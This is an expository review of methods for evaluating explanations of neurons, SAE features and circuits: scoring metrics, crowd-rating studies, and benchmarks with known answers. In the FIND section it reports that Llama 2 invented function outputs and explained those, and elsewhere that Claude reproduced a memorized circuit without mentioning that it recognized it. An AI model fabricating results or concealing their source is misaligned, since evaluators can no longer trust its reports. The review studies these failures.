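Top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the sample from the unit's strongest activations and half at random, makes a good metric fail. Bills and colleagues used it, as did Anthropic's researchers for SAE features, because predicting activations over a whole dataset with a language model costs too much. In the version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, each half had 25 inputs. If the concept is present in one input in a thousand, an explanation that covers twice as many inputs as it should adds about one false positive per thousand inputs. The chance that 25 random inputs include any of these is about 2.5 percent. In the simulation, correlation fell for 2.7 percent of such units. For nearly all the others, the sample contained no evidence that the explanation was too broad.

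*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the method of Bills and colleagues gives a high score to the overly broad explanation "stop" for a feature that activates on "don't stop". It also warns that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the study used short word patterns with wildcards as explanations, which a computer can match with little computation. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it was almost always right where it matched but missed nearly half of the activations.

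Oikarinen and colleagues think top-and-random sampling explains why Huang and colleagues measured fairly low F1 for explanations that had scored 0.8 or better. It is probably only part of the reason. The explanations also had low recall, missing about half of the activating text, and a bias towards recall can't account for that. Weaker activations are a more likely cause, since a sample of the strongest activations mostly leaves them out.

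One remedy is to keep the uneven sample but weight each input to correct for how likely it was to be chosen. Another is to use harder negatives, because, as EleutherAI notes, random counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports AUC, on up to 50 activating excerpts and 50 random inactive ones per feature, but adds up to 50 inactive excerpts on which a similar feature is active. For the "don't stop" feature, these might include other uses of "stop".

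Evaluations that generate their own inputs tend to err in the opposite direction. *LINE* (2026) grades explanations of image-recognition neurons by generating pictures of the concept and checking whether they activate the neuron more than a control set of ordinary photographs. Its metrics, inverse AUC and mean activation difference, both fail the Missing Labels Test because they barely react to missing labels. That helps here, since some of the control photographs will contain the concept without carrying the label. But it also means that "Labrador" could score as well as "dog" on a neuron that responds to all dogs. Huang and colleagues avoided this by measuring precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text, then combining the two into F1.

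### What passing is worth

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as necessary conditions, so a metric that passes may still be a poor one. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but when they added 1 to every activation in a bird-recognition model, it went from one of the best metrics at picking out the correct explanations to nearly useless. The other metrics' results did not change. Adding a constant does not matter to how the network functions, since the next layer can absorb it.

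The averages also hide some weak results. For the output neurons of one scene classifier, F1 and IoU detected the missing labels only 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for AUPRC and 99 percent for correlation.

Real explanations probably don't go wrong at random. When the correct explanation is "dog", an explainer that goes too broad is likely to say "animal", not "dog or a random assortment of other things". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test, replacing the random labels with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Scores changed for some of the failing metrics, but the five that had passed still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

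They also compared the metrics on neurons with known concepts, measuring how consistently each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, precision 0.80, and recall 0.67. Precision scored almost as high as F1 even though it fails the Missing Labels Test. Most of the neurons were output neurons, which may not be typical. Still, correlation has the strongest support overall, and the same group used it in a later crowd study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025).

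Even with a good metric, researchers must still decide how high a score an explanation needs. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives each unit of a scene classifier whichever of 1,825 labels scores best. This method always produces a label, even for a unit that no label on the list describes well. One unit is labeled an airplane detector with an IoU of 9 percent, measured over pixels. "Airplane" may well be the best label on the list, but that IoU corresponds to an F1 of only 0.17.

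### Where the framework stops

NeuronEval covers claims about which inputs activate a unit, and it handles awkward ones quite well. For example, if a neuron responds to three unrelated things, the concept can be "any of these three", and an explanation that names only one of them has lower recall. But the framework doesn't cover claims about how a unit affects the model's output. Those claims concern a different function, from the activation to the output, and testing them requires changing the activation. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this gap perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework.

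The framework also requires a single number per input, so it excludes attention heads, which produce many numbers per input. An evaluator could choose one of them, such as the weight that head 9.9 gives to the recipient's name, and correlate it with a concept. That would test whether the head attends to the name, but not whether the head copies it. Explanations of whole activations, such as the one for the rabbit couplet, fit the framework even less well, because there is no list of activations across inputs to compare them with.

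## Running a human rating study: sampling, noise and cost

Measuring a correlation requires a concept label for every input in the probing dataset, including the thousands on which the unit is inactive. The NeuronEval group found a way to estimate the correlation using paid raters at a tolerable price. They released a first version of the study in 2025 and a revised one, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the next year. Both versions follow the same steps: choose inputs, collect several ratings of each, combine the ratings, and estimate the correlation. Many of the numbers changed between the versions, some of them a lot.

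The study covers neurons in two image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The probing dataset is the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both versions estimate that labelling every image for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600, enough for three ratings of each image at $0.004 per rating. Doing this for 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation would cost $600,000.

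### Choosing the inputs

A random sample of images would cost less, but most concepts are rare. Each ImageNet class, such as "ground beetle", has 50 validation images, so a random sample of 180 images has an 84 percent chance of including no ground beetles. Such a sample can't show how the neuron responds to them.

*Importance sampling* draws the informative inputs more often and then gives each of them less weight. To estimate the average of some quantity $h(x)$ over a dataset in which each input has probability $p(x)$, the evaluator draws a sample $S$ from a different distribution $q(x)$ and computes

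$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

If $q$ makes a beetle photograph 100 times as likely to enter the sample, the photograph gets a hundredth of the weight. The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that could sample every relevant input, but some choices make it much less variable. Its variance depends on $q$ only through the average of $(h\,p/q)^2$, which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $|h|\,p$.

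Pearson correlation is the average of $\bar{a}_i \bar{c}_i$, the standardised activation times the standardised label. All images have the same $p$, so the best sampling distribution is

$$q^{*}(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

This samples each image in proportion to how much it contributes to the correlation. Unfortunately, the formula requires the labels $c_i$, which are what the study is trying to collect. Oikarinen and colleagues get around this by guessing the labels with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They then mix in some uniform sampling in case the guesses are wrong:

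$$q(x) = 0.8\,q^{\text{SigLIP}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x)$$

The second term also keeps $p/q$ from exceeding 5, so a single image that SigLIP misjudged can't dominate the estimate.

How much this helps depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated samples of 180 images for 2,048 neurons and measured the error in the correlation as a percentage of its true value. For the 1,059 neurons whose concepts SigLIP detects almost perfectly, the average error fell from 68 percent with uniform sampling to 9 percent. For the 217 whose concepts it detects little better than chance, the error fell only from 27.1 to 26.8 percent. The savings are largest for concepts that an automatic labeller already detects well, where human raters are least needed. Where no such labeller exists, sampling in proportion to the squared activation is a reasonable fallback. It did worse than sampling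 with SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling.

### Collecting the ratings

The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each task, a worker saw an explanation and 15 images, and selected the images that contained the concept. Workers who did not know what a ground beetle was could look it up. The workers never saw an activation or judged a neuron, so they only had to make the kind of judgment that people make fairly reliably.

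Oikarinen and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent. They paid $0.05 per task, plus a $0.01 fee to the platform. They timed a task at about 15 seconds, which works out to pay of about $12 an hour.

Even these workers made a lot of mistakes. The 2025 version estimated that a rater gives the wrong answer 13 percent of the time, and the 2026 version raised this to 23 percent. At either rate, when a concept is rare, most of the images a rater marks as containing it don't. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept and a rater errs on 13 percent of images, whether or not the concept is there. The rater correctly marks about 9 of the 10 but also wrongly marks about 129 of the other 990, so only 6 percent of the marked images contain the concept. At an error rate of 23 percent, the rater marks about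 8 images correctly and 228 wrongly.

Suppose a neuron is active on exactly those 10 images, so the explanation is perfect. The neuron's activity has a correlation of 1 with the true labels, but only 0.21 with the 13-percent rater's labels and 0.13 with the 23-percent rater's. An evaluator who trusted these raters' labels would wrongly reject the explanation.

### Combining the ratings

The usual remedy is to ask several people and take a majority vote. If three raters each err independently 23 percent of the time, their majority is wrong 13 percent of the time. A majority vote of the 2026 version's three raters is therefore about as accurate as one rater was thought to be in the 2025 version. With majority voting, the perfect explanation above would still get a correlation of only 0.21.

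Majority voting ignores how rare the concept is. Two votes out of three are decent evidence for something common, but for a rare concept they are more likely to be two mistakes. Bayes' rule takes this into account. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before anyone rates the image, that the concept is present, and let $\eta$ be the error rate. If $k$ of $m$ raters say yes, the label becomes

$$c = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{k}\,\eta^{\,m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{\,k}\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

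which is the probability that the concept is present given the ratings. With $\eta = 0.23$ and the study's default of $\pi = 0.05$, three yes votes out of three give a label of 0.66, and two out of three give only 0.15. A majority vote would have counted both as 1. In the example of the perfect explanation, these labels raise the correlation from 0.21 to about 0.35, which is better but still far from 1.

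A better prior helps more. The study's preferred version replaces the fixed $\pi$ with SigLIP's estimate for each image. If SigLIP puts the probability of a beetle at 0.5, two yes votes out of three give a label of 0.77 instead of 0.15. The label then combines human and machine judgment. Statistical models of this kind are well established for crowd labels, and Paun, Carpenter and colleagues note in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that they have proven better than majority voting at recovering correct labels.

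The formula assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every image, which is probably wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a validation test where nine workers rated each image, kappa was 0.395. But if each rater had an independent 23 percent chance of error on every image, kappa could not exceed $(1 - 2 \times 0.23)^2$, or about 0.29. The workers agreed more than that, perhaps because some images mislead several people in the same way. Extra raters help less with such images. A more elaborate model with a separate error rate for each image did slightly worse, possibly because nine ratings are too few to estimate each rate.

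Agreement was even lower in the main study, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16. When three of the authors rated images for the validation test, their kappa was 0.77, so more careful raters would probably improve agreement a lot.

### What the savings amount to

The two versions report quite different savings:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rater error | 13% | 23% |
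| Ratings per pair | 90 images × 2 raters | 180 images × 3 raters |
| Cost per pair | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Cost of 1,000 pairs | $720 | $2,160 |
| Same accuracy by the usual method | $108,000 | about $90,000 |
| Saving from sampling | about 30-fold | about 13-fold |
| Saving from aggregation | about 5-fold | about 3-fold |
| Saving from both | 150-fold | about 40-fold |
| Expected error in the correlation | 12–16% | 20–25% |

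The "usual method" is uniform sampling with majority voting. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, a workshop poster by Oikarinen and colleagues gave a third estimate, a cost reduction from $45,000 to $800, or about 60-fold. The estimates depend heavily on how noisy the raters are and how much accuracy the evaluator wants, so a new study with different raters will probably save a different amount. The 2026 version uses three times as many ratings per pair as the 2025 version, but its expected error is still larger, so $0.72 looks too low a price for a reliable score.

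Importance sampling accounts for most of the saving. In the simulation for the 2026 version, a study that used Bayesian aggregation without importance sampling needed 25 times as many ratings as one that used both.

The validation test also showed how many human ratings are needed before they add anything to SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues compared each approach with ImageNet's labels and found that SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per pair. They recommend using SigLIP alone below 100 ratings per pair, the hybrid between 100 and 1,000, and human ratings alone above 1,000. The main study bought 540 ratings per pair, so its human ratings alone were probably less accurate than the automated score. The comparison somewhat favors SigLIP, because the validation used ImageNet classes chosen to be fairly unambiguous. Human ratings would be more useful for concepts that SigLIP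 can't recognize.

### Which explanations won

The study compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each network. *Linear Explanations* looks for concepts whose presence predicts a neuron's activation over its whole range. It can produce weighted sums such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat, but here it could use only one concept. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT also choose a concept from a list. DnD and MAIA use language models to write descriptions, and MAIA is an agent that runs its own experiments.

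*Beyond Top Activations* reports these average correlations, first with human ratings and a fixed prior, then with SigLIP's estimates as the prior:

| Method | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT-B-16, fixed | ViT-B-16, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
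| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, as it had in the 2025 version. Its lead over INVERT, DnD and MAIA is statistically significant with either prior, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is significant only with the SigLIP prior. With the fixed prior, the p-values are 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B-16, so the human ratings alone don't establish which of these top two methods is better.

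SigLIP may have biased this result in favor of Linear Explanations. It guided the sampling, supplied the prior, and helped select the five finalists in an automated preliminary round. It also supplied the concept labels from which Linear Explanations built its explanations. If SigLIP gets a concept wrong, Linear Explanations may make the same mistake, and the prior may then favor the mistaken explanation. Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2 in the prior changed the results little, but the two models are closely related and may share errors.

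A separate test without raters gives some reassurance. For each class in a new dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest to the class name, then measured how well that neuron detected the class. Neurons chosen using Linear Explanations detected the classes best on all three datasets, though on one they scored only 0.727 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.726.

The two methods that use language models did surprisingly badly, probably because they focus on the strongest activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific for the rest of the range. They were also inconsistent. MAIA gave the best explanation of one ResNet-50 neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but returned "Undetermined Selectivity" for some others. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that such methods would do better on SAE features, whose top examples better represent the whole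 range.

All the scores are low, partly because the explanations really do fit the neurons imperfectly. One ResNet-50 neuron, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. But rater noise also lowers the correlations, as the perfect explanation showed, and the choice of prior alone more than doubled one method's score. The ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than their scores, and a correlation of 0.2 from a crowd study shouldn't be compared with the same figure from clean labels.

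### A million features

The estimate below uses the crowd study's prices to calculate what it would cost to have people rate the explanations of a large SAE. Nobody has run a study of this size.

At $0.72 a pair, rating one explanation for each of a million features would cost $720,000. At the 2026 version's price of $2.16 a pair, it would cost $2.16 million, and comparing five explainers would cost $10.8 million. Relying on people alone would take more than 1,000 ratings per pair and cost more than $4 million for one explanation per feature. The cheapest of these studies would cost 3,600 times the $200 that Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing the explanations.

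At about nine minutes per feature, rating a million features would take 150,000 hours, or 75 years of full-time work.

These figures are probably too low for language models, because raters take longer to read a passage of text than to look at a photograph. SAE features are also active on very few tokens, so the study would depend even more on a cheap model to find good candidates.

These Mechanical Turk prices are now historical, since TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* (2026) gave September 30, 2026 as the platform's closing date. They may also have been too low. Kauffman (2026), writing as someone who relied on the platform for full-time work, describes that work as typically underpaid in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. The study's figure of $12 an hour assumes that workers go as fast as the researchers did. Workers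 who took 30 seconds per task would earn $6 an hour.

### Limits that money does not lift

A large AI company could pay a few million dollars for ratings if it thought the results were worth it. It could also pay for more careful raters, and the authors' own level of agreement suggests this would be worthwhile, though some other problems would remain.

Few people have the expertise to rate some of these explanations. Almost anyone can learn to recognise a ground beetle, but checking whether attention head 9.9 copies a name takes someone who understands attention heads and can run experiments on them. Higher pay might draw some experts from other work, but it would not quickly produce many more. Using lay raters instead can distort the results. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that they may favour simple descriptions over more accurate ones that require specialist knowledge.

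Collecting more ratings doesn't settle what an ambiguous explanation means. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether a green plastic chair in a garden counts as a vibrant green element in nature. The Bayesian formula treats this disagreement as error, because it assumes that the concept is either present or absent. If 60 of 100 raters say yes, it returns a probability of almost 1 that the concept is present, even though the raters are split over what the words mean. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest letting raters mark a case as indeterminate. That would record the ambiguity, but the evaluator would still have to decide how to score it.

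Ratings go out of date when the explainer changes. A label records whether a concept is present in an image, so if researchers retrain the network, they can compare the same labels with the new activations without asking people to label the images again. But if the explainer changes "dog" to "dog's face", someone has to look at the images again. Methods that choose concepts from a fixed list can reuse many old labels, while a language model that writes free text rarely repeats its exact wording.

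The study, for example, ran DnD with Llama 3.1 8B and MAIA with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, both far behind the models of late 2026. Its low scores for these methods are therefore little guide to how they would do with a current model, and finding out would require new ratings. Rating 100 neurons would cost only $216, so the delay may matter more than the money. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* points out that dependence on human evaluation slows research because every new hypothesis takes longer to test. Crowd ratings are too slow for a team that revises its explainer every day or a training procedure that rewards thousands of explanations an hour.

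## Comparing explanations with expert analyses and known answers

Experts have already published the roles of some network components, and an evaluator can reuse those judgments instead of collecting new ones. In a *replication-based evaluation*, the evaluator gives an explainer a component that experts have analyzed and checks whether the explainer reaches the same conclusion. Researchers test AI agents this way in machine learning engineering and astrophysics. Evaluators can use the same published answers for every version of the explainer, so grading a new version takes little extra work.

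### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues collected six analyses in which researchers had described every component of a circuit and grouped them by function. Some components are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token position separately after the attention heads have moved information between positions.

| Task | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the recipient's name ("Mary") | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
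| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Supply the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the color of one object from a list | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Say what a particular box contains | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It could see which tokens a head attends to, and it had two other standard tools. The *logit lens* converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token. *Activation patching* replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, then measures how the model's prediction changes. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds of experiments. Claude then sorted the components into groups and described each group.

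For comparison, a one-pass system gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments run with the same tools and prompted it for an explanation straight away.

OpenAI's GPT-5 acted as the judge. It read an explanation alongside all the published descriptions for that circuit and picked the one that matched. Haklay and colleagues used three measures:

- *Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components for which the judge picked the description of the right published group.
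- *Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the descriptions of whole groups. For each of the agent's groups, it is the share of members that the judge's choice places correctly, averaged over the groups.
- *Component assignment accuracy* compares the groupings and ignores the descriptions, so it needs no judge. It pairs the agent's groups with the published ones in whatever way gives the most overlap, then reports the share of components in matching groups.

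The published acronym circuit, for example, has eight heads in groups of four, three and one. If the agent found the group of four but merged the other two, seven of the eight heads would be in matching groups, for an assignment accuracy of 87.5 percent.

Both systems scored fairly well, though they usually fell short of a perfect match. The agent did about as well as the one-pass system, even though it ran more experiments.

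Some of these scores are easier to get than they look. In the task about years, the published grouping puts all the MLPs in one group and all the heads in the other, so a system could reproduce it without running an experiment. In the task about boxes, 40 of the 64 entries are "value fetcher" heads, which find the object in the right box and copy it forward. An explainer that described every head this way would be right 62 percent of the time.

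### Errors in the answer key

An explainer loses marks for disagreeing with a published label even if the label is wrong. The researchers who analyzed Pythia-160M called head 2.6 a "previous token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent did not consistently find this pattern in its experiments, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token got the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The label describes the head's role in one task, so this result doesn't quite refute it, but an explainer might have had good reason to call the head something else.

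The value fetchers fit their label even less consistently. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. Head 24.5 did so in 17 percent of examples, and in 66 percent its output favored one of the wrong objects in the prompt. The label may still be a fair summary of what the 40 heads do together, but it looks like a poor description of head 24.5. An explainer that described this head accurately would probably lose a mark.

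### How the explainer got there

Comparing final answers also ignores how each system reached them. In the Mary-and-John task, the agent wrote a sentence that mentions David twice to test whether a head responds to a name's position or to the person's identity. The one-pass system could not run follow-up tests like this. If both systems arrive at the published description, they get the same score, even though only the agent tried to disprove its hypothesis.

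Haklay and colleagues see the agent's experiments as a key advantage that their measures don't capture. They may be right, but the scores would also be equal if the experiments added little. The comparison with published answers can't show which explanation is correct.

### Memorized circuits

The more serious problem is that the explainer's training data may have included the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it tools or web access. Their published transcript lists 16 of the 18 heads by layer and number under the correct labels, with only a couple of mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

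The ordinary results did not make this obvious. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations avoided the published terminology, though the one-pass system once described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published analysis perfectly, which might have reassured an evaluator that the systems were working from the evidence.

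An explainer can also come close to the published answer by guessing. Claude said repeatedly that it did not know the circuit for the boxes task, but it still outlined a plausible algorithm that ties each object to its box, finds the box in question, then fetches the object. This broadly matches the published analysis. Claude was wrong about where the heads would be, putting the fetching in layers 8 to 11, while the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. That error would hardly matter in the evaluation, because the system is told which head to explain and the judge only checks the role. Researchers have published few circuits of this kind, and many of them involve copying something from earlier in the prompt, so an informed guess will often be close.

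### Mixing in noise

To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before either system saw them. They shuffled the numbers in each result at random and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

The system receives the real results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. If Claude were just reciting the published answer, its accuracy should hardly depend on $\alpha$. Haklay and colleagues ran both systems on the Mary-and-John task at seven levels of noise, with three random seeds each. Accuracy fell substantially once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so both systems must have been using the results.

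Accuracy barely changed when $\alpha$ was below 0.7, which is harder to interpret. Claude may have been filling in the answer from memory, or it may have recovered the real pattern from the noisy numbers. The second explanation is plausible. In one prompt, for example, head 9.9 gave 0.81 of its attention to the correct name, Joseph. If shuffling moved this 0.81 to another token and left Joseph with almost nothing, then at $\alpha = 0.7$ Joseph would have about 0.24 and the other token about 0.57. The wrong token would get more attention in that prompt, but shuffling would usually pick a different kind of token in the next one, while the correct name would keep getting around 0.24. A careful reader of ten such prompts could therefore work out what the head does.

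The drop above 0.7 doesn't rule out help from memory either, because a model that already knows the answer can use it to decide which pattern in messy results to believe. The test shows that Claude needed evidence, but it can't show how well Claude would have done on a circuit it had never read about.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that swaps weights between heads and needs no published answers. Evaluators can also avoid memorized findings by building something new whose workings they know from the start.

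### Functions with a known rule

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides 2,275 small functions for explainers to investigate. An explainer can run a function on any input but can't see how it works. Of the functions, 1,000 operate on numbers, 1,000 operate on strings of letters, and 275 imitate parts of a language model. Some of these 275 respond to a concept, such as road transport, or to either of two concepts. Others apply a factual relation, such as giving the capital of a country.

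Many of the functions include complications that researchers have found in real networks. Some combine two operations, some add random noise, and some follow a different rule for certain inputs. For example, one function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, in which case it returns "undefined".

To make a concept function, Schwettmann and colleagues asked a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is related to the concept and 0 if it isn't. The function's output is

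$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. A GPT-4 agent investigating the road transport function began with ordinary words and got 0.98 for "car" and almost 0 for "cat". It went on to try "bus" (0.98), "bicycle" (0.41), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost 0), and concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles.

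Schwettmann and colleagues graded the explanations in two ways. For numbers and strings, the explainer also wrote code, and the evaluator compared the code's outputs with the function's. A numeric explanation succeeded if its normalized squared error was below 0.1, and a string explanation had to match the function exactly on test inputs. For descriptions in English, another language model read the description and picked which of three examples came from the function. The other two came from different functions, so guessing would score 0.33.

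GPT-4, the best of the four models they tested, had these success rates:

| Functions | Graded on | Agent choosing its own inputs | Fixed examples only | Agent starting from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 0.33 | | |
| Strings | Code | 0.23 | | |
| Strings | Description | 0.82 | | |
| Concepts | Description | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | Description | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

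These figures are old, but some of the failures are still instructive. The agent did badly on concepts when it had to find its own inputs, because it tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving the agent ten starting examples, two of them relevant, fixed most of this. Llama 2, a weaker model, often didn't run the function at all. It made up outputs for "dog" and "tree" and then explained those. An evaluator who saw only the final description couldn't tell that this had happened.

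The two grades for strings differ so much because the test of descriptions is lenient. One function changes the last letter of a word and then reverses the word, which turns "apple" into "flppa". A description that mentioned only the reversal would fail an exact test, but it would still be enough to choose "flppa" over "APPLE".

The same leniency makes it hard to tell when a description leaves out an exception. GPT-4 almost never discovered that a relation broke down for part of its range, yet its descriptions of these relations scored slightly higher than its descriptions of intact ones. Only two of the ten test questions came from the affected part. Schwettmann and colleagues could see the problem because they had added the exceptions themselves, but someone evaluating a description of a real neuron wouldn't know there were any to look for.

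Asking a language model to compare the explanation with the true answer did not solve this. GPT-4 judged that "transportation" and "road transportation" described the same function. A judge that matches explanations with published descriptions could make the same kind of mistake, particularly if the published groups differ in small but important ways.

The built-in answer is also not always exact. The hiking function averaged only 0.38 on words that people had listed as related to hiking. The function for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on unrelated words. An accurate explanation of these functions might therefore differ from their labels, much as an accurate description of head 24.5 would differ from the published one.

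Schwettmann and colleagues say that FIND tests "necessary, but not sufficient" abilities. An explainer that can't find an exception in a simple function probably won't find one in a neuron, but one that succeeds on the function may still miss an exception in a neuron.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a similar test of another explainer, SASC, which summarizes the phrases that activate a function most. SASC recovered 88 percent of the known answers, but only about 67 percent when its creators restricted the text it could search or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even the lower figure overstates how well SASC works, because the search text came from the same dataset as the concepts.

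### Synthetic neurons

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built 85 synthetic neurons to test their agent MAIA, one of the five methods in the crowd study. Each synthetic neuron is an object detector that takes a text description of what to find. Given an image, it returns a confidence score for the object's presence and highlights the relevant region, so MAIA can study it with the same tools it uses on a real neuron. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and others to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

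Eight interpretability researchers explained a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw the true label with two descriptions and chose the closer one. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of MILAN, an older system that describes a fixed set of images, 73 percent of the time. They preferred the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's 83 percent of the time, and MAIA's to the researchers' 53 percent of the time. With ten workers judging each of about 21 neurons, 53 percent is too close to half to show whether they preferred MAIA's descriptions or the researchers'.

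Choosing between two descriptions shows which is closer to the truth, but not whether either is correct. For a neuron that detects tails, one choice was between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, but it wrongly excludes smooth tails.

Results on real neurons suggest that the tests on synthetic neurons somewhat overstated MAIA's performance. In another experiment, people read a description of a real neuron and tried to pick which of four sets of images strongly activated it. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

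| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

The researchers' descriptions were the most useful for all three networks, and for DINO they led by 14 percentage points. The tasks are different, so part of the gap may come from how people used the descriptions. Synthetic neurons are also likely to be easier to describe, because each started as a short English phrase and so must have a correct short description.

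There is no such guarantee for real neurons. Rott Shaham and colleagues note that their detector can't imitate neurons that detect edges, or ones that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern in both flower petals and bicycle tires. The detector works only from a description in words, so the benchmark leaves out neurons like these, which are hard to describe.

### Circuits compiled from programs

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used test objects much closer to real networks. Their benchmark has 84 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A compiler produced each transformer from a short program, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each component's assigned job. Khan and colleagues could therefore trace 163 components back to the lines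 of code they implement.

One of these transformers calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "c, x, a" it should return 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP detects each "x", and then an attention head averages the results. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary-and-John task because models may have memorized its circuit.

The agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by changing the component's activations. It then describes the component, assigns it one of five general role labels, and explains what the whole circuit does. Two language models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted. On a sample that people also graded, the models' grades agreed well with the human grades (kappa was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions).

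Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained model. The analysis that identified this circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested, so those models were unlikely to have memorized it. The researchers determined reference roles for the circuit's ten components by experiment, and three people graded the explanations.

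| Model running the agent | Role label, compiled circuits | Description, compiled circuits | Whole task, compiled circuits | Llama circuit: correct / partly correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 6 / 3 / 1 |

The scores for role labels are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the label "mapper", so always choosing it would score 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test, and none of the models did very well on them.

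Experiments helped more here than they had in the comparison with published circuits. Without the testing stage, accuracy on the whole task fell from 0.83 to 0.69 for Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude, but only from 0.63 to 0.60 for GPT-5.4. This somewhat supports the view that agreement with published labels can hide the value of good research, though the agents also differ in other ways, so this isn't a direct test.

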